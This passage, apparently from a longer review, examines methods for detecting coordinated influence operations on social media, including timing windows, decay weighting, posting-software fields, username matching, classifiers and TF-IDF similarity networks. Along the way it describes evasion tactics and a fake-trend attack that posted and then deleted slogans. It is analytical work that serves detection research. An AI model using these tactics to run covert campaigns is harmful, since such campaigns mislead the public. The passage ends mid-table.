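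A burst of posts may be weak evidence of an influence operation. Tian and Rizoiu studied 23 Telegram channels, most of which drew on the same Iranian news sources. In the hours after Iran's missile attack of 13 April 2024, these channels posted at 13.5 times their usual rate, compared with 3.8 times for other political channels. Nobody has identified the 23 channels as an influence operation, and newsrooms that cover Iran would also post more after such an attack.

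Orders and news cause bursts of posting, whether a person or a language model writes the posts. A model can shorten the time between an order and the first posts, and word each account's posts differently, but the accounts still turn to the same subject at the same time. Timing is most useful as evidence when a burst starts before outsiders could have known about the subject, or stops when only insiders had a reason to stop.

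### Synchrony and the choice of window

Researchers measure synchrony by comparing accounts in pairs. They first choose an action, such as reposting, and a time window. For each pair, they count co-actions, the times both accounts acted on the same item within the window. They then link every pair whose count reaches a threshold and look for groups of linked accounts.

Suppose three accounts repost some of the same posts, and the threshold is two co-actions.

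| | Account A | Account B | Account C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 09:00 | 09:01 | 09:30 |
| Post 2 | 11:20 | 11:21 | 11:55 |
| Post 3 | 15:05 | 15:45 | no repost |

With a one-minute window, A and B have two co-actions and C has none, so the method links only A and B. With a one-hour window, A and B have three co-actions, and C has two with each of them, so the method links all three. The longer window has produced a false alarm if C is an ordinary reader who sees the same posts half an hour later, but the shorter window has missed a campaign account if C is working more slowly through the same list as A and B. An analyst cannot tell which is true from the times alone without an estimate of how often independent users would act within the same window.

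This example counts any two reposts no further apart than the window. Many studies instead divide the day into fixed windows, which is faster to compute. With one-minute windows fixed to the clock, reposts at 09:00 and 09:01 would fall into different windows, and A and B would lose their link. Overlapping windows reduce the problem, as Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues explain in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024). If hour-long windows start every half hour, two actions up to 30 minutes apart always share a window. Whether actions 30 to 60 minutes apart share one depends on where they fall relative to the window boundaries.

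*Setting the clock* (Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi, 2026) measured how much these choices matter. In 14 of the 26 campaigns for which Seckin and colleagues had collected control accounts, the researchers linked accounts that reposted the same post within 10 seconds, 1 minute, 15 minutes, 1 hour, 6 hours, 12 hours or 1 day of each other. They merged each window with the next, used a standard algorithm to find groups of closely linked accounts, and used the labels only to score the result.

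No single window length suited every campaign. In the Egypt–UAE and Ghana–Nigeria campaigns, more than 80 per cent of even the short windows contained a group made up mostly of campaign accounts, but almost none did in the Armenian campaign and one of the Venezuelan ones. Longer windows made slower campaigns detectable, but they also brought more ordinary users into the groups, so precision generally fell. Overlapping the windows made hardly any difference, although merging neighbouring windows had already partly solved the problem of activity being split between them.

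The precision figures probably overstate how well short windows work. Panayiotou and colleagues calculated precision only for windows in which at least one group had a majority of campaign accounts, and an analyst without labels would not know which windows those were. The ten-second results also depend on timestamps with seconds, which Twitter's public files lack. If the control posts have seconds and the campaign posts do not, campaign accounts that reposted at any point in the same minute look simultaneous, while the controls are spread over six windows. Panayiotou and colleagues do not discuss this problem, so their results for windows of a minute or more are safer to rely on.

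The best time window therefore depends on the campaign. Researchers can identify it by its score only if they already know which accounts belong to the campaign, so they can't choose a window this way for a new operation.

### Replacing the window with gradual decay

Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, avoid a fixed window by letting a co-action count for less as the delay grows. The strength of the link between accounts u and v for one type of action is:

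w(u, v) = Σ over shared items Σ over delays e^(−β × delay) / (n − 1)

For each action by one account, the delay is the time until the other account's next action on the same item. The method collects delays in both directions, so repeated co-actions add up. The number of accounts that used the item is n. A co-action counts in full if only two accounts used the item, but for a thousandth if 1,001 did, which keeps a popular hashtag from linking everyone who used it. The decay rate β sets how quickly a co-action's weight falls as the delay grows.

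In the example above, three accounts shared posts 1 and 2, and two shared post 3. With β at 0.1 per minute, the link between A and B is:

e^(−0.1) / 2 + e^(−0.1) / 2 + e^(−4) / 1 = 0.45 + 0.45 + 0.02 = 0.92

Both of C's links are only 0.04. With β at 0.01, the link between A and B is 1.66, and C's links are 0.72 and 0.73. The decay rate thus has much the same effect as the window. A co-action loses half its weight every seven minutes when β is 0.1, and every 69 minutes when β is 0.01.

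Iannucci and colleagues choose β without labels. They try values from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.01, build a network for each, and divide its accounts into groups. They keep the value with the highest modularity, a measure of how much more connection strength lies inside the groups than would be expected in a random network. Reposts, hashtags, mentions and links each get a separate network layer with its own β, so the method can treat reposts as fast and hashtags as slow. A final step uses all four layers to assign every account to a group, including genuine users, so a person still has to judge which groups are suspicious.

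The method passed nearly all of its simulated tests, each with six coordinating accounts and 40 ordinary ones. These tests were easy because the ordinary accounts acted at random times throughout a week, with no shared daily rhythm or breaking news. A harder test used all 26 labelled campaigns and compared 20 methods, including five versions of the new one. Iannucci and colleagues ranked the methods on each campaign and averaged the ranks, so a method that always came first would score 1. The table lists 13 of the 20 methods.

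| Method | Average rank, weighted precision | Average rank, all six measures |
|---|---|---|
| Decay, four layers together | 3.12 | 5.10 |
| Same mention within five minutes | 3.38 | 4.74 |
| Same hashtag within five minutes | 5.58 | 5.18 |
| Decay, reposts only | 5.85 | 5.67 |
| Decay, mentions only | 8.00 | 7.84 |
| Similar sequences of actions (Nwala et al.) | 8.23 | 7.06 |
| Decay, hashtags only | 8.81 | 7.99 |
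| Decay, links only | 9.54 | 10.37 |
| Same link within five minutes | 9.96 | 10.74 |
| Repost within 60 seconds of the original | 11.08 | 10.56 |
| Repost within 30 seconds of the original | 12.77 | 12.58 |
| Repost within 10 seconds of the original | 13.65 | 12.87 |
| Same repost within seven days | 15.35 | 15.04 |

Of the other seven, three are filtered versions of the five-minute methods, two are neural networks, one compares wording and one searches for identical hashtag sequences.

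The four-layer method had the highest weighted precision, but a fixed five-minute window on mentions came close and did better across all six measures. For hashtags and mentions, the fixed window beat gradual decay on both rankings. The new method's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from combining several kinds of action, and less from how it treats time. Combining them also means an analyst need not guess whether a new campaign will rely on hashtags, reposts or something else.

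Weighted precision, which Iannucci and colleagues devised, also has a gap. For groups of size n in which a share p are campaign accounts, it is:

weighted precision = Σ n p² / Σ n p

Two groups of ten, with nine and three campaign accounts, score (8.1 + 0.9) / (9 + 3) = 0.75. To penalise methods that break a campaign into fragments, Iannucci and colleagues set p, the share of a group's accounts that belong to the campaign, to zero for an account left on its own. But such an account then adds nothing to either sum, so a method that pairs two campaign accounts and leaves 500 others on their own scores a perfect 1. This matters because they report high precision but low recall for the best group found by the four-layer method, which makes the method better suited to finding a reliable first piece of a campaign than all of it.

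All 20 methods also benefit from the gaps in the control data. On days without control posts, campaign accounts can form links only with one another, which makes their groups look purer than they would on a live platform.

### What the length of the delay reveals

In the South Korean case, copied posts were much more closely synchronised than reposts. Keller and colleagues found that when several of the intelligence service's accounts posted identical text, more than half of the copies appeared in the same second and over 85 per cent within a minute. Some agents used TweetDeck, a program that controls several accounts from one screen, and others apparently pasted the text by hand. When accounts reposted the same tweet, only 20 per cent of the reposts fell within a minute of each other, and a window had to be a week long to include 99 per cent. A one-minute window would therefore catch most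 of the copied posts but miss most of the reposts, even though the same agents made both.

Other operations also used posting software. Pote and colleagues counted 3,877 different posting programs across 43 operations in Twitter's archive, though many are apps that anyone might use.

Comparing synchrony over two window lengths can help separate software from people. Tian and Rizoiu measured how unevenly a group of Telegram channels' combined posts were spread over time, then divided this by the unevenness expected after shifting each channel's timeline by a random number of whole weeks. The shift keeps each channel's routine but breaks any connection between channels, so a score of 1 means no synchrony beyond the shared routine. The 23 channels scored 1.48 in ten-minute windows but only 1.10 in one-minute windows. They tended to post within the same few minutes but much less often within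 the same minute, which fits people reacting to a common news feed better than one program posting everywhere at once. A cluster of channels advertising cryptocurrency also scored 1.48 in ten-minute windows, so synchrony of this strength is not unique to political channels.

Keller and colleagues point out that hiding coordination has two drawbacks: rewording each message takes work, and spreading messages out means publishing fewer of them in a given period. A language model removes almost all the work of rewording, so a detector that looks for identical sentences posted within a minute would fail even if the accounts posted as closely together as before. Spreading posts out still hinders a campaign that relies on many accounts posting at once, for instance to make a hashtag trend, but it is easy when there is no hurry, since software can add random delays. Reposts and shared links need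 no new wording, so their synchrony depends only on how an operator controls the accounts.

*Five myths about influence operations* (Ferrara, 2026) found that the wording of accounts in seven state campaigns had drifted away from that of the 2016 Russian trolls, but the accounts still coordinated 7 to 70 times more tightly than matched ordinary users.

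## Single accounts: posting software, creation dates and habits of action

Measuring synchrony requires at least two accounts. An analyst with only one can still examine its posting software, creation date, name and description, and the order of its actions.

### Posting software

Twitter used to show which program sent each post, for example "Twitter for iPhone". Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2018), in *Disinformation Warfare*, found that most Russian campaign accounts posted through Twitter's website, while random users mostly posted from phones. This is consistent with staff working at office computers, but also with anyone else who posts from a desk.

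Saeed, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Web of Disinformation*, studied the posting-software field in data that Twitter released in 2018 and 2019 on 19 campaigns with 30,478 accounts. Seven scheduling services, including TweetDeck, Hootsuite and IFTTT, sent 15.6 million of the posts. On average, these services sent 30 per cent of a campaign's posts, but they sent almost all the posts in some Venezuelan campaigns.

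Marketing departments and newsrooms use the same scheduling services, so a newspaper's scheduled posts leave the same entry in the data as a troll farm's. The entry shows which software sent the post, and it becomes evidence of deception only when it contradicts the identity the account's owner claims. A scheduler is normal for a news site but odd for a supposed pensioner who chats about politics all day.

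Some of the program names were deceptive. Twitter required every program to have a unique name, so people registered near-copies of the official ones. A program called "Twitter for  Android", with two spaces before "Android", sent 106,636 campaign posts, and "Twitter for iphons" sent 12,523. Such names were presumably meant to pass for the official app at a glance, so they are better evidence of bad intent than the use of a scheduler.

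An account's use of these imitations is weaker evidence of a state operation. Saeed and colleagues conclude that only state-backed accounts used them, because a random 1 per cent of all posts from 2022 contained only two posts from any of them. But the campaigns used the double-space program mainly between 2013 and 2015, so a sample from 2022 is a poor test. In the 2017 sample, the team found 2,696 accounts that had used the program, and their detector flagged only 116 of them. If the detector was right, about 96 per cent of the program's users were not part of a campaign.

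Four campaigns used the double-space program in the same years. Saeed and colleagues suggest that the states were coordinating, or that someone was selling them the tool. A seller with many customers fits the 2,696 accounts better. The accounts may also have used the program before a state operator acquired them. Unrelated campaigns in the archive reposted the same spam, such as offers to follow anyone who shared a post, which is typical of services that sell followers.

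The posting software field does little to distinguish most campaign accounts from ordinary ones. Campaign accounts used an average of 2.50 programs and ordinary accounts 2.26. Twitter's own apps and website sent 67 per cent of an average campaign account's posts and 72 per cent of an ordinary account's. The large differences are at the extremes, where one campaign account used 115 programs and no ordinary account used more than 16.

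The field also did not record who or what wrote the text. A post written by a language model and published through Hootsuite would have the entry "Hootsuite", and an AI agent operating the ordinary phone app would produce the same entry as any other user of that app.

### Creation dates, descriptions and changes of identity

Operators often open accounts in batches, as they did for the Chinese network of 2020. A creation date alone is weak evidence, because many ordinary people join in any month. It becomes more useful when accounts created in the same weeks also share a username pattern or description style.

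Merhi, Rajtmajer and Lee (*Information Operations in Turkey*, 2021) read the profile descriptions in two Russian and two Chinese releases by hand. Some Chinese accounts had random keystrokes such as "hgfdsa". Accounts from both countries had descriptions built from the same template, a string of short phrases such as "Food aficionado. Alcohol expert. Introvert." Software that fills in such a template, or a dealer who sells ready-made accounts, would explain the overlap even if the Russian and Chinese operators had no contact.

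A repurposed account may show a break in its history, such as a new language, topic or posting software. Saeed and colleagues cite earlier research that found hijacked accounts by looking for sudden departures from the owner's habits. People also change phones, jobs and countries, so a break justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that the account has a new owner.

Deleting old posts hides such breaks, and Seckin and colleagues list deletion among the known ways to avoid detection. If an account opened in 2014 and its oldest visible post is from last month, the owner may have deleted earlier posts or may not have posted until then. An outsider can tell which only with a copy of the posts, or at least the post count, from an earlier date.

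Outsiders can still see some of these signals in 2026. X profiles show the username, description, follower counts and the month the account opened. In November 2025 X added a panel that shows the account's country and how many times its username has changed, but not the earlier names. X no longer shows the posting program on its site or provides it through the API. Researchers can still study it in older data, because the files that Seckin and colleagues released include the program name and creation date for both campaign and control accounts.

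### How a Turkish network replaced its accounts

Merhi and colleagues investigated whether the network tied to the youth wing of Turkey's ruling party, the AKP, continued after the June 2020 takedown. They picked 13 live accounts that had exchanged reposts and mentions with the removed accounts and posted similar material. They then collected the accounts that followed or were followed by these 13, excluded President Erdoğan and the official accounts he followed, and kept only accounts opened in 2020.

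| | Removed by Twitter | Found live |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 7,340 | 7,973 |
| Accounts that had posted | 6,270 | 7,502 |
| Posts | 36.9 million | 9.3 million |
| Period | June 2009 to April 2020 | January 2020 to January 2021 |
| Reposts as a share of posts | 74% | 53% |
| Accounts that called themselves a backup | 68 | 112 |
| Accounts that said they replaced a suspended one | 27 | 47 |
| Accounts that called themselves "national" or used the related hashtags | 6 | 214 |

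The post totals are not directly comparable, because Twitter's API returned at most 3,200 recent posts for each live account.

Some users openly ran several accounts. In their profiles they listed a main account, another for reposts, and a backup in case Twitter suspended the main one. After a suspension they opened a replacement and often said so in its description. The "national" accounts declared their support for the government and urged like-minded users to follow one another. Because these accounts were open about their loyalties, the network is hard to distinguish from a crowd of real supporters.

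The removed and live accounts overlapped briefly. Of the 1,426 removed accounts that posted in 2020, all but four posted for the last time in January. That month, removed accounts contacted live ones 530 times. They reposted the live accounts 455 times and named them in 72 "follow trains", posts that list users for readers to follow. Merhi and colleagues see this as a handover, in which old accounts helped new ones find an audience. However, the January network contains only 40 of the 7,973 live accounts, so it is direct evidence of a handover to at most those 40.

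Many of the other removed accounts had last posted in 2018 or 2019. Twitter had apparently been suspending accounts in the network for years before its June announcement, and the operators were probably replacing them routinely by then.

To find replacements that did not announce themselves, the team compared the usernames of removed and live accounts:

similarity = (L − d) / L

Here L is the combined length of the two names, and d is the number of characters that must be added or deleted to turn one into the other. If a removed account was called kartal_ank and a live one kartal_ank06, L is 22 and d is 2, so the similarity is 0.91. The team counted a pair as a replacement if the similarity exceeded 0.9. They also accepted pairs above 0.6 if the two accounts had similar descriptions, nearly the same display name, or at least two contacts in common. These rules gave 169 pairs.

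Some of the 169 matches may be coincidences. Two strangers who share a common Turkish name could easily pass the looser rule, and Merhi and colleagues did not run the same search on ordinary Turkish accounts to see how often that happens. In other countries' releases, they found 151 pairs between two Chinese releases but only three between two Russian ones. They conclude that the method works for China and not for Russia, but the size of the files could explain the difference. The Chinese releases offered 102 million possible pairs and the Russian ones 1.5 million, so the Chinese search had 68 times as many chances and found 50 times as many matches.

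By December 2021 Twitter had suspended 2,454 of the live accounts, or 31 per cent. The team treated these as probable members of the operation, although Twitter also suspends accounts for spam, abuse and security problems.

They then fine-tuned a Turkish language model on the posts of 3,569 removed accounts and 3,571 random Turkish-speaking users. Its F1 was 0.885 on removed accounts it had not seen, but 0.709 on the live accounts that were later suspended. The topics had changed in the meantime. After further training on the first live accounts to be suspended, its F1 on later suspensions rose to 0.801.

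Before the further training, the model flagged 79 per cent of the live accounts that Twitter suspended and 77 per cent of those it did not. Either most of the surviving accounts also belonged to the operation, or the model had learned to recognise government supporters. The control accounts were random Turkish speakers, not AKP voters, so the test cannot rule out the second explanation. Merhi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate operators from sincere supporters, and do not claim that every live account was part of the operation.

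### Classifiers trained on past campaigns

*Content-Based Features Predict Social Media Influence Operations* (Alizadeh, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known early test of how long such a classifier stays useful. It used Chinese, Russian and Venezuelan campaigns on Twitter and a Russian campaign on Reddit. The campaign data included about 8,000 accounts and 7.2 million posts, according to the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs' *Tracking Misinformation Campaigns in Real-Time Is Possible, Study Shows* (2020). The control accounts belonged to randomly selected Americans and politically engaged Americans.

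The classifier judged one post and its link at a time. Some features described the post itself, such as when it was posted, how many words it had and whether it linked to a news site. Others compared it with what everyone else was posting. One recorded whether the linked site was among the 25 political sites that campaign accounts shared most. These comparisons could expose odd combinations, such as a Russian account mentioning Hillary Clinton in a post that linked to a local news story, where ordinary users might mention the mayor.

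The team trained a new classifier for each month and ran 463 tests. In the easiest tests, the classifier had to recognise campaign posts from the period it was trained on. Harder tests used posts from the following month, new accounts, a later release by the platform, or the same country's posts on another platform. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the campaign and control classes, ranged from 0.74 to 0.99. Slashdot's *AI System Detects Posts By Foreign 'Trolls' On Facebook and Twitter* quotes a team member who put accuracy near 99 per cent for Venezuela and at 90 or 91 per cent for China. Russian posts were the hardest to detect and became harder over time. In every campaign, results worsened the further ahead the classifier had to predict.

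The researchers found no fixed set of features that worked everywhere. Venezuelan accounts stood out because they only reposted certain people and topics, while Russian ones chose unusual links and hashtags. *Are Influence Campaigns Trolling Your Social Media Feeds?*, by Alizadeh, Buntain and colleagues, offers an explanation for why the method worked at all. Campaigns that need large volumes of posts hire low-skilled workers, often foreigners, who must be taught what a normal post looks like. Managers then judge all the workers by the same targets, which makes their output uniform. A language model can already write a normal American post, so the need for training no longer applies when a model does the writing. The posts might still be uniform if an operator gives every account much the same instructions.

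Luceri, Boniardi and Ferrara (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect Influence Campaigns in Social Media*, also found that existing detectors did worse on newer data. They trained on the earlier part of each campaign and tested on different accounts from the later part. Detectors built on the language model Llama 2 matched or beat the older methods, but became less accurate when given several kinds of information at once.

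Saeed and colleagues wanted a detector that would work on campaigns that were not in its training data. They described each account with 45 features and trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to separate 500 campaign accounts from 500 accounts in Twitter's random sample. They did this once with Russian and once with Iranian campaign accounts, and averaged the results.

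| Features used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile and activity, such as account age, followers and language | 0.963 | 0.962 | 0.963 |
| Posting hours | 0.848 | 0.929 | 0.889 |
| Writing style | 0.847 | 0.900 | 0.874 |
| Posting software | 0.572 | 0.711 | 0.642 |
| All together | 0.979 | 0.976 | 0.978 |

Posting software was the weakest feature by a wide margin. Its F1 is below the 0.67 that a detector would get by flagging every account when the two groups are the same size. This comparison is rough, because the accuracy that Saeed and colleagues report for this version does not fit groups of equal size. They say that the feature caught some accounts that the others missed.

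The two most useful features were the number of mentions per post and the share of posts that were reposts. The second helped because campaign accounts reposted less than ordinary accounts. In Saeed and colleagues' comparison, reposts made up an average of 16 per cent of a campaign account's posts and 31 per cent of an ordinary account's. Saeed and colleagues also describe heavy reposting as a habit of state campaigns, and in one campaign reposts made up 78 per cent of all posts, but an analyst who treated heavy reposting as suspicious in this comparison would have flagged the wrong group.

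When trained only on the Internet Research Agency's accounts, the detector caught 24,247 of 25,667 accounts from other campaigns, about 94 per cent. It wrongly flagged 11 of 629 new ordinary accounts, or 1.75 per cent, the highest false-alarm rate for any training campaign. At these rates, if there were a thousand ordinary accounts for every campaign account, about 95 per cent of the accounts it flagged would be ordinary.

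The choice of control accounts may also partly explain the 94 per cent. Every test used the same 500, drawn from a random sample of posts, which favours people who post a lot. They had published more than twice as many posts as the average campaign account. A detector that had only learned the traits of people in such a sample would appear to work on every campaign.

The search among users of the double-space program was a test on unlabelled accounts. At the error rate above, about 47 of the 116 flagged accounts would be false alarms. Words typical of the flagged accounts included "followers", "unfollowers" and "stats", which suggest programs that track followers. Others were "igualdad" (equality) and "8m", a Spanish abbreviation for International Women's Day. Some of the flagged accounts may therefore have belonged to spammers or activists. Saeed and colleagues point to reposts that these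 accounts shared with known campaigns, but say they have no definite proof.

They also argue that evading the detector would make operators' work much harder. An operator who gave up scheduling tools, for example, would have to send every post by hand. That argument was reasonable for paid staff, but an AI agent can use an ordinary app all day at little cost.

### The order of an account's actions

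*Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) tried to identify campaign accounts from what they do next in a given situation. Of the 944 accounts that Reddit had linked to the Internet Research Agency, 797 had no activity left to collect and others had almost none, which left 99. The control accounts came from 11,965 users of 15 communities about news, politics, human rights and sexual identity.

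The method sorts an account's history into 12 situations, such as having just received a reply that disagrees, and six possible next actions. The account can start a thread, comment on someone else's thread, wait for a reply, or answer another comment in agreement, disagreement or neither. If an account received ten disagreeing replies, then waited after six of them, started a new thread after three and answered one in disagreement, its row for that situation would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with zeros for the other actions. The full table of 72 numbers, which the paper calls the account's policy, is the input to a classifier.

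For each test, Schneider and colleagues paired every campaign account with a control account that had a history of similar length. Policies estimated by simple counting gave a macro-F1 of 0.939. A neural network trained to imitate each account's behaviour scored 0.949, and a classifier that used the meaning of the posts scored 0.912. With only an account's first three actions, counting still scored 0.914, but the text classifier fell to 0.742. Campaign accounts tended to begin with several new threads in quick succession, while new users more often began with replies.

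The method makes some use of text, since a language model reads each reply to decide whether it agrees or disagrees. Reading the replies seems to add little. A simpler version of the method by Nwala et al., which used only the three basic actions and the rough gaps between them, scored 0.898 after ten actions, compared with 0.895 to 0.902 for the policies. Small differences between the scores mean little, because the policies did no better with ten actions than counting is reported to have done with three.

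False alarms are a bigger problem. After ten actions, the imitation method caught 89 per cent of the campaign accounts but also flagged 8.5 per cent of the control accounts. Half of the 99 campaign accounts mostly started threads, and another 31 mostly commented directly on other people's. Hardly any of these accounts joined a conversation. A newspaper posting links to its own articles or a small business promoting itself may behave the same way. The control accounts came from discussion communities and probably included few of either, so the test does not show how often the method would wrongly flag such accounts.

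Schneider and colleagues also simulated hijacked accounts, each with a history of 100 actions that switched from an ordinary user's policy to a campaign account's. When the switch came after ten actions, the policy method had an F1 of 0.901 and the text method 0.881. When it came halfway through, the policy method no longer had an advantage, with an F1 of 0.861 compared with 0.866 for the text method.

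The classifiers consistently missed three of the 99 accounts. All three mostly replied to other people, and replies made up 77.5 per cent of one account's actions. Their posts contained no obvious propaganda, so Reddit may have flagged them by mistake, or their operators may have used them as personal or cover accounts. An operator who wanted to copy them would need accounts that hold conversations. That was expensive for a troll farm, which had to pay people to read and answer each thread, but a language model can do both cheaply.

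## Amplification: shared hashtags, reposts, links and copied text

To make a topic look popular, a campaign needs many accounts to push the same hashtag, repost the same posts, share the same links or paste the same text. Each shared item connects these accounts, and a researcher who has the posts can measure how strongly they are connected.

### How campaigns fake popularity

Twitter's Serbian release of April 2020 consists mostly of amplification. The 8,558 removed accounts promoted President Aleksandar Vučić and his party, the SNS. *Fighting Like a Lion for Serbia* (Bush, 2020) found that over 85 per cent of their more than 43 million posts were reposts. ASPI counted 37.8 million posts in the same release but found nearly the same share of reposts. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of April 2020 Twitter takedowns linked to Saudia Arabia, the UAE* gives totals for what the accounts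 promoted.

| What the accounts did | Times |
|---|---|
| Posted links to the party's site and three friendly news sites | over 8.5 million |
| Reposted the party's official account | over 4.5 million |
| Used the hashtag #vucic or #Vucic | over 2 million |
| Reposted the pro-party newspaper Informer | over 1.8 million |
| Reposted Vučić | 1.7 million |

The accounts also filled opposition hashtags, such as #1od5miliona ("1 of 5 million", the name of a protest movement), with pro-government posts. They posted many hostile replies to opposition politicians to make them look unpopular.

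Hardly anyone reacted to the accounts themselves. The median account had 66 followers and got four reactions in its lifetime, and 3,244 accounts got none. Bush attributes this partly to the many accounts that only reposted Vučić and his allies. Those reposts added to the politicians' totals, which the release does not include.

A hashtag can help a campaign without becoming popular. In December 2019 a network that Twitter tied to marketing firms in Egypt, the UAE and Saudi Arabia pushed an Arabic hashtag calling the Libyan prime minister a traitor. A sympathetic news site and YouTube channel then ran stories presenting the network's hashtags as a sign of public anger in Libya. *Blame it on Iran, Qatar and Turkey* (2020) calls this "hashtag laundering" and notes that the hashtags did not go viral. People who read the stories could believe Libyans were angry without having seen any of the posts.

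Other operators targeted Twitter's list of trending topics directly. Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019), in *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, found more than 19,000 fake trends in Turkey, pushed by more than 108,000 accounts. These fake trends made up at least 47 per cent of the country's top five daily trends. Agencies sold the service openly, and the slogans ranged from election messages to an advertisement for a café.

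The attack worked because Twitter updated its list of trends every five minutes without checking whether the posts it had counted still existed. Software controlling a large set of accounts had each one post the chosen slogan once, all within a few minutes, with some random dictionary words to get past the spam filter. One such post read "to organize milk frost deposit panel" in translation. The software then deleted the posts, but the slogan still began to trend, and the buyer could write the first posts that people saw when they clicked on it. Sometimes real users then began posting the slogan too. None did so with the café's slogan, but one supporting Ekrem İmamoğlu in Istanbul's 2019 election rerun started as a fake trend at 17:11, and popular accounts later picked it up.

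Many of the accounts belonged to real people. Elmas and colleagues signed up one of their own accounts for a free-followers scheme that collected passwords, and over six months someone used it to post and delete 563 times. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) reports that the deletions usually came before the slogan reached the trending list, so the owners had little chance of noticing.

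Takedown archives lack posts that users deleted before the takedown, so they would miss attacks in which accounts post a slogan simultaneously and then delete the posts together. Elmas and colleagues could study these attacks only because they had a 1 per cent sample of Twitter's live stream, which included deletion notices. They recognised the attacks partly by the nonsense words in the posts. They judged at the time that text generators could not yet write short posts about a brand-new slogan, and would cost too much. Current language models can write such posts easily, so the remaining evidence is the simultaneous posting and deletion.

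How far amplifiers reach depends partly on their position in the repost network. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, simulated messages spreading from the campaign accounts in Twitter's archive, giving each account that received a message a 30 per cent chance of passing it to each of its reposters. They compared these with messages from the same number of well-connected accounts. Messages from the Ecuadorian and most of the Iranian campaign accounts spread further than those from the well-connected accounts, while messages from the Russian, Chinese and Thai accounts generally spread less far. These estimates of potential reach are probably too favourable to the campaigns, because the control data include so few posts per account that ordinary users look less connected than they were. In reposts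 from the 2019 British election, accounts that a detector had flagged as coordinated often had only about a tenth of the maximum direct influence possible for that number of accounts.

### From shared items to groups of accounts

Researchers detect amplification by turning the shared items into a network of accounts. Suppose they collect posts from 1,000 accounts during an election in a district where the government plans to build a dam. Three of the accounts used four hashtags as follows.

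| Hashtag | Accounts that used it, of 1,000 | Weight | Uses by A | Uses by B | Uses by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #election | 500 | 0.30 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| #debate | 200 | 0.70 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| #StopTheDam | 10 | 2.00 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| #DamFacts | 10 | 2.00 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If the researchers compared the raw counts, A would look most like C, since both wrote mainly about the election. But half of the 1,000 accounts used #election, so sharing it means little. A scheme called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) therefore gives rare items more weight:

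w(u, i) = f(u, i) × log(N / n(i))

Here f(u, i) is the number of times account u used item i, N is the number of accounts in the data, and n(i) is the number of those accounts that used item i. With base-10 logarithms, #election has a weight of log(1000/500) = 0.30 and #StopTheDam has a weight of log(1000/10) = 2. Multiplying each count by its weight gives 1.8, 1.4, 4 and 2 for A; 0.3, 0, 6 and 4 for B; and 1.5, 2.1, 0 and 0 for C.

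The next step is to compare each pair of accounts by cosine similarity, which runs from 0 for accounts with nothing in common to 1 for accounts with the same mix of items:

cos(u, v) = Σ w(u, i) × w(v, i) / (√Σ w(u, i)² × √Σ w(v, i)²)

For A and B this is:

(1.8 × 0.3 + 1.4 × 0 + 4 × 6 + 2 × 4) / (5.02 × 7.22) = 32.5 / 36.2 = 0.90

| Pair | Similarity of raw counts | Similarity after weighting |
|---|---|---|
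| A and B | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| A and C | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| B and C | 0.23 | 0.02 |

The weighting has reversed the order. If the researchers connect every pair above 0.8, they connect A with B and leave C out. They then look for groups in the resulting network. The simplest kind is a connected component, in which a chain of connections joins every account to every other. Two accounts at opposite ends of a chain may share nothing, so some studies use algorithms that find more densely connected groups.

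Cosine similarity does not measure how much an account posts. Two unrelated accounts that each used #election once and no other hashtag have a similarity of exactly 1. Researchers therefore first drop accounts with too few items to compare.

### The framework of Pacheco and colleagues

The same steps work for anything two accounts can share. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) set them out as a general framework in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* and tried it on five kinds of shared trace in unlabelled Twitter data.

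| Shared trace | Subject | Rule for connecting two accounts | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usernames | Accounts that people had checked with a bot detector | Both had used the same name at some time | 7,879 accounts, the largest group with 722 |
| Images | Hong Kong protests | Among the top 1% of pairs by similarity | 315 accounts in three groups |
| Hashtag sequences | 2018 US midterm elections | Same ordered sequence of five or more hashtags in a day | 1,809 accounts over about three months |
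| Reposted posts | The White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation | Among the top 0.5% of pairs | Groups for and against the organisation |
| Posting times | 25 cryptocurrencies | Among the top 0.5% of pairs | Groups promoting particular coins, and spammers |

Only the last two used both TF-IDF and cosine similarity. For hashtag sequences, a single match was enough to link two accounts, because independent users are very unlikely to post the same long sequence.

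Pacheco and colleagues chose hashtag sequences because they expected operators to reword their posts with GPT-2, an early language model, but keep the same hashtags, since those determine which audience finds the posts. Their data did not really test this. On the day they illustrate, the largest group had 404 accounts, all posting through Backfire Trump, an app that sent President Trump a message on the user's behalf after each gun death. One of the smallest was a pair of accounts that shared an animal welfare group's list of endorsed candidates. Both groups were coordinated in the literal sense, but neither looks like a covert operation.

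The groups were not all automated either. In two of the three cases where Pacheco and colleagues could run a bot detector, most of the coordinated accounts had scores typical of people. The method is therefore as likely to find a team of paid staff as a botnet, and an analyst cannot use it to tell which of the two is behind a group.

A rule that keeps the top 1 per cent of pairs always returns some pairs, even from data that contain no campaign. Pacheco and colleagues recommend that someone read the posts in every suspicious group. They checked samples by hand to estimate precision but had no way to measure recall.

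### Which trace finds which campaign

*Unmasking the Web of Deceit* compared five traces, using campaign accounts from six countries or pairs of countries in Twitter's archive and the control accounts of Nwala et al. Co-link means sharing the same links, and co-repost means reposting the same posts. Fast repost means repeatedly reposting the same users within seconds. Hashtag sequence here means the order of the hashtags in a single post, and text similarity connects accounts with closely matching posts.

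The table gives the average AUC of each trace, first with settings from earlier studies and then with settings tuned on the labels. The remaining columns show the percentage of campaign accounts that each network captured.

| Trace | AUC, earlier settings | AUC, tuned | China | Cuba | Egypt–UAE | Iran | Russia | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
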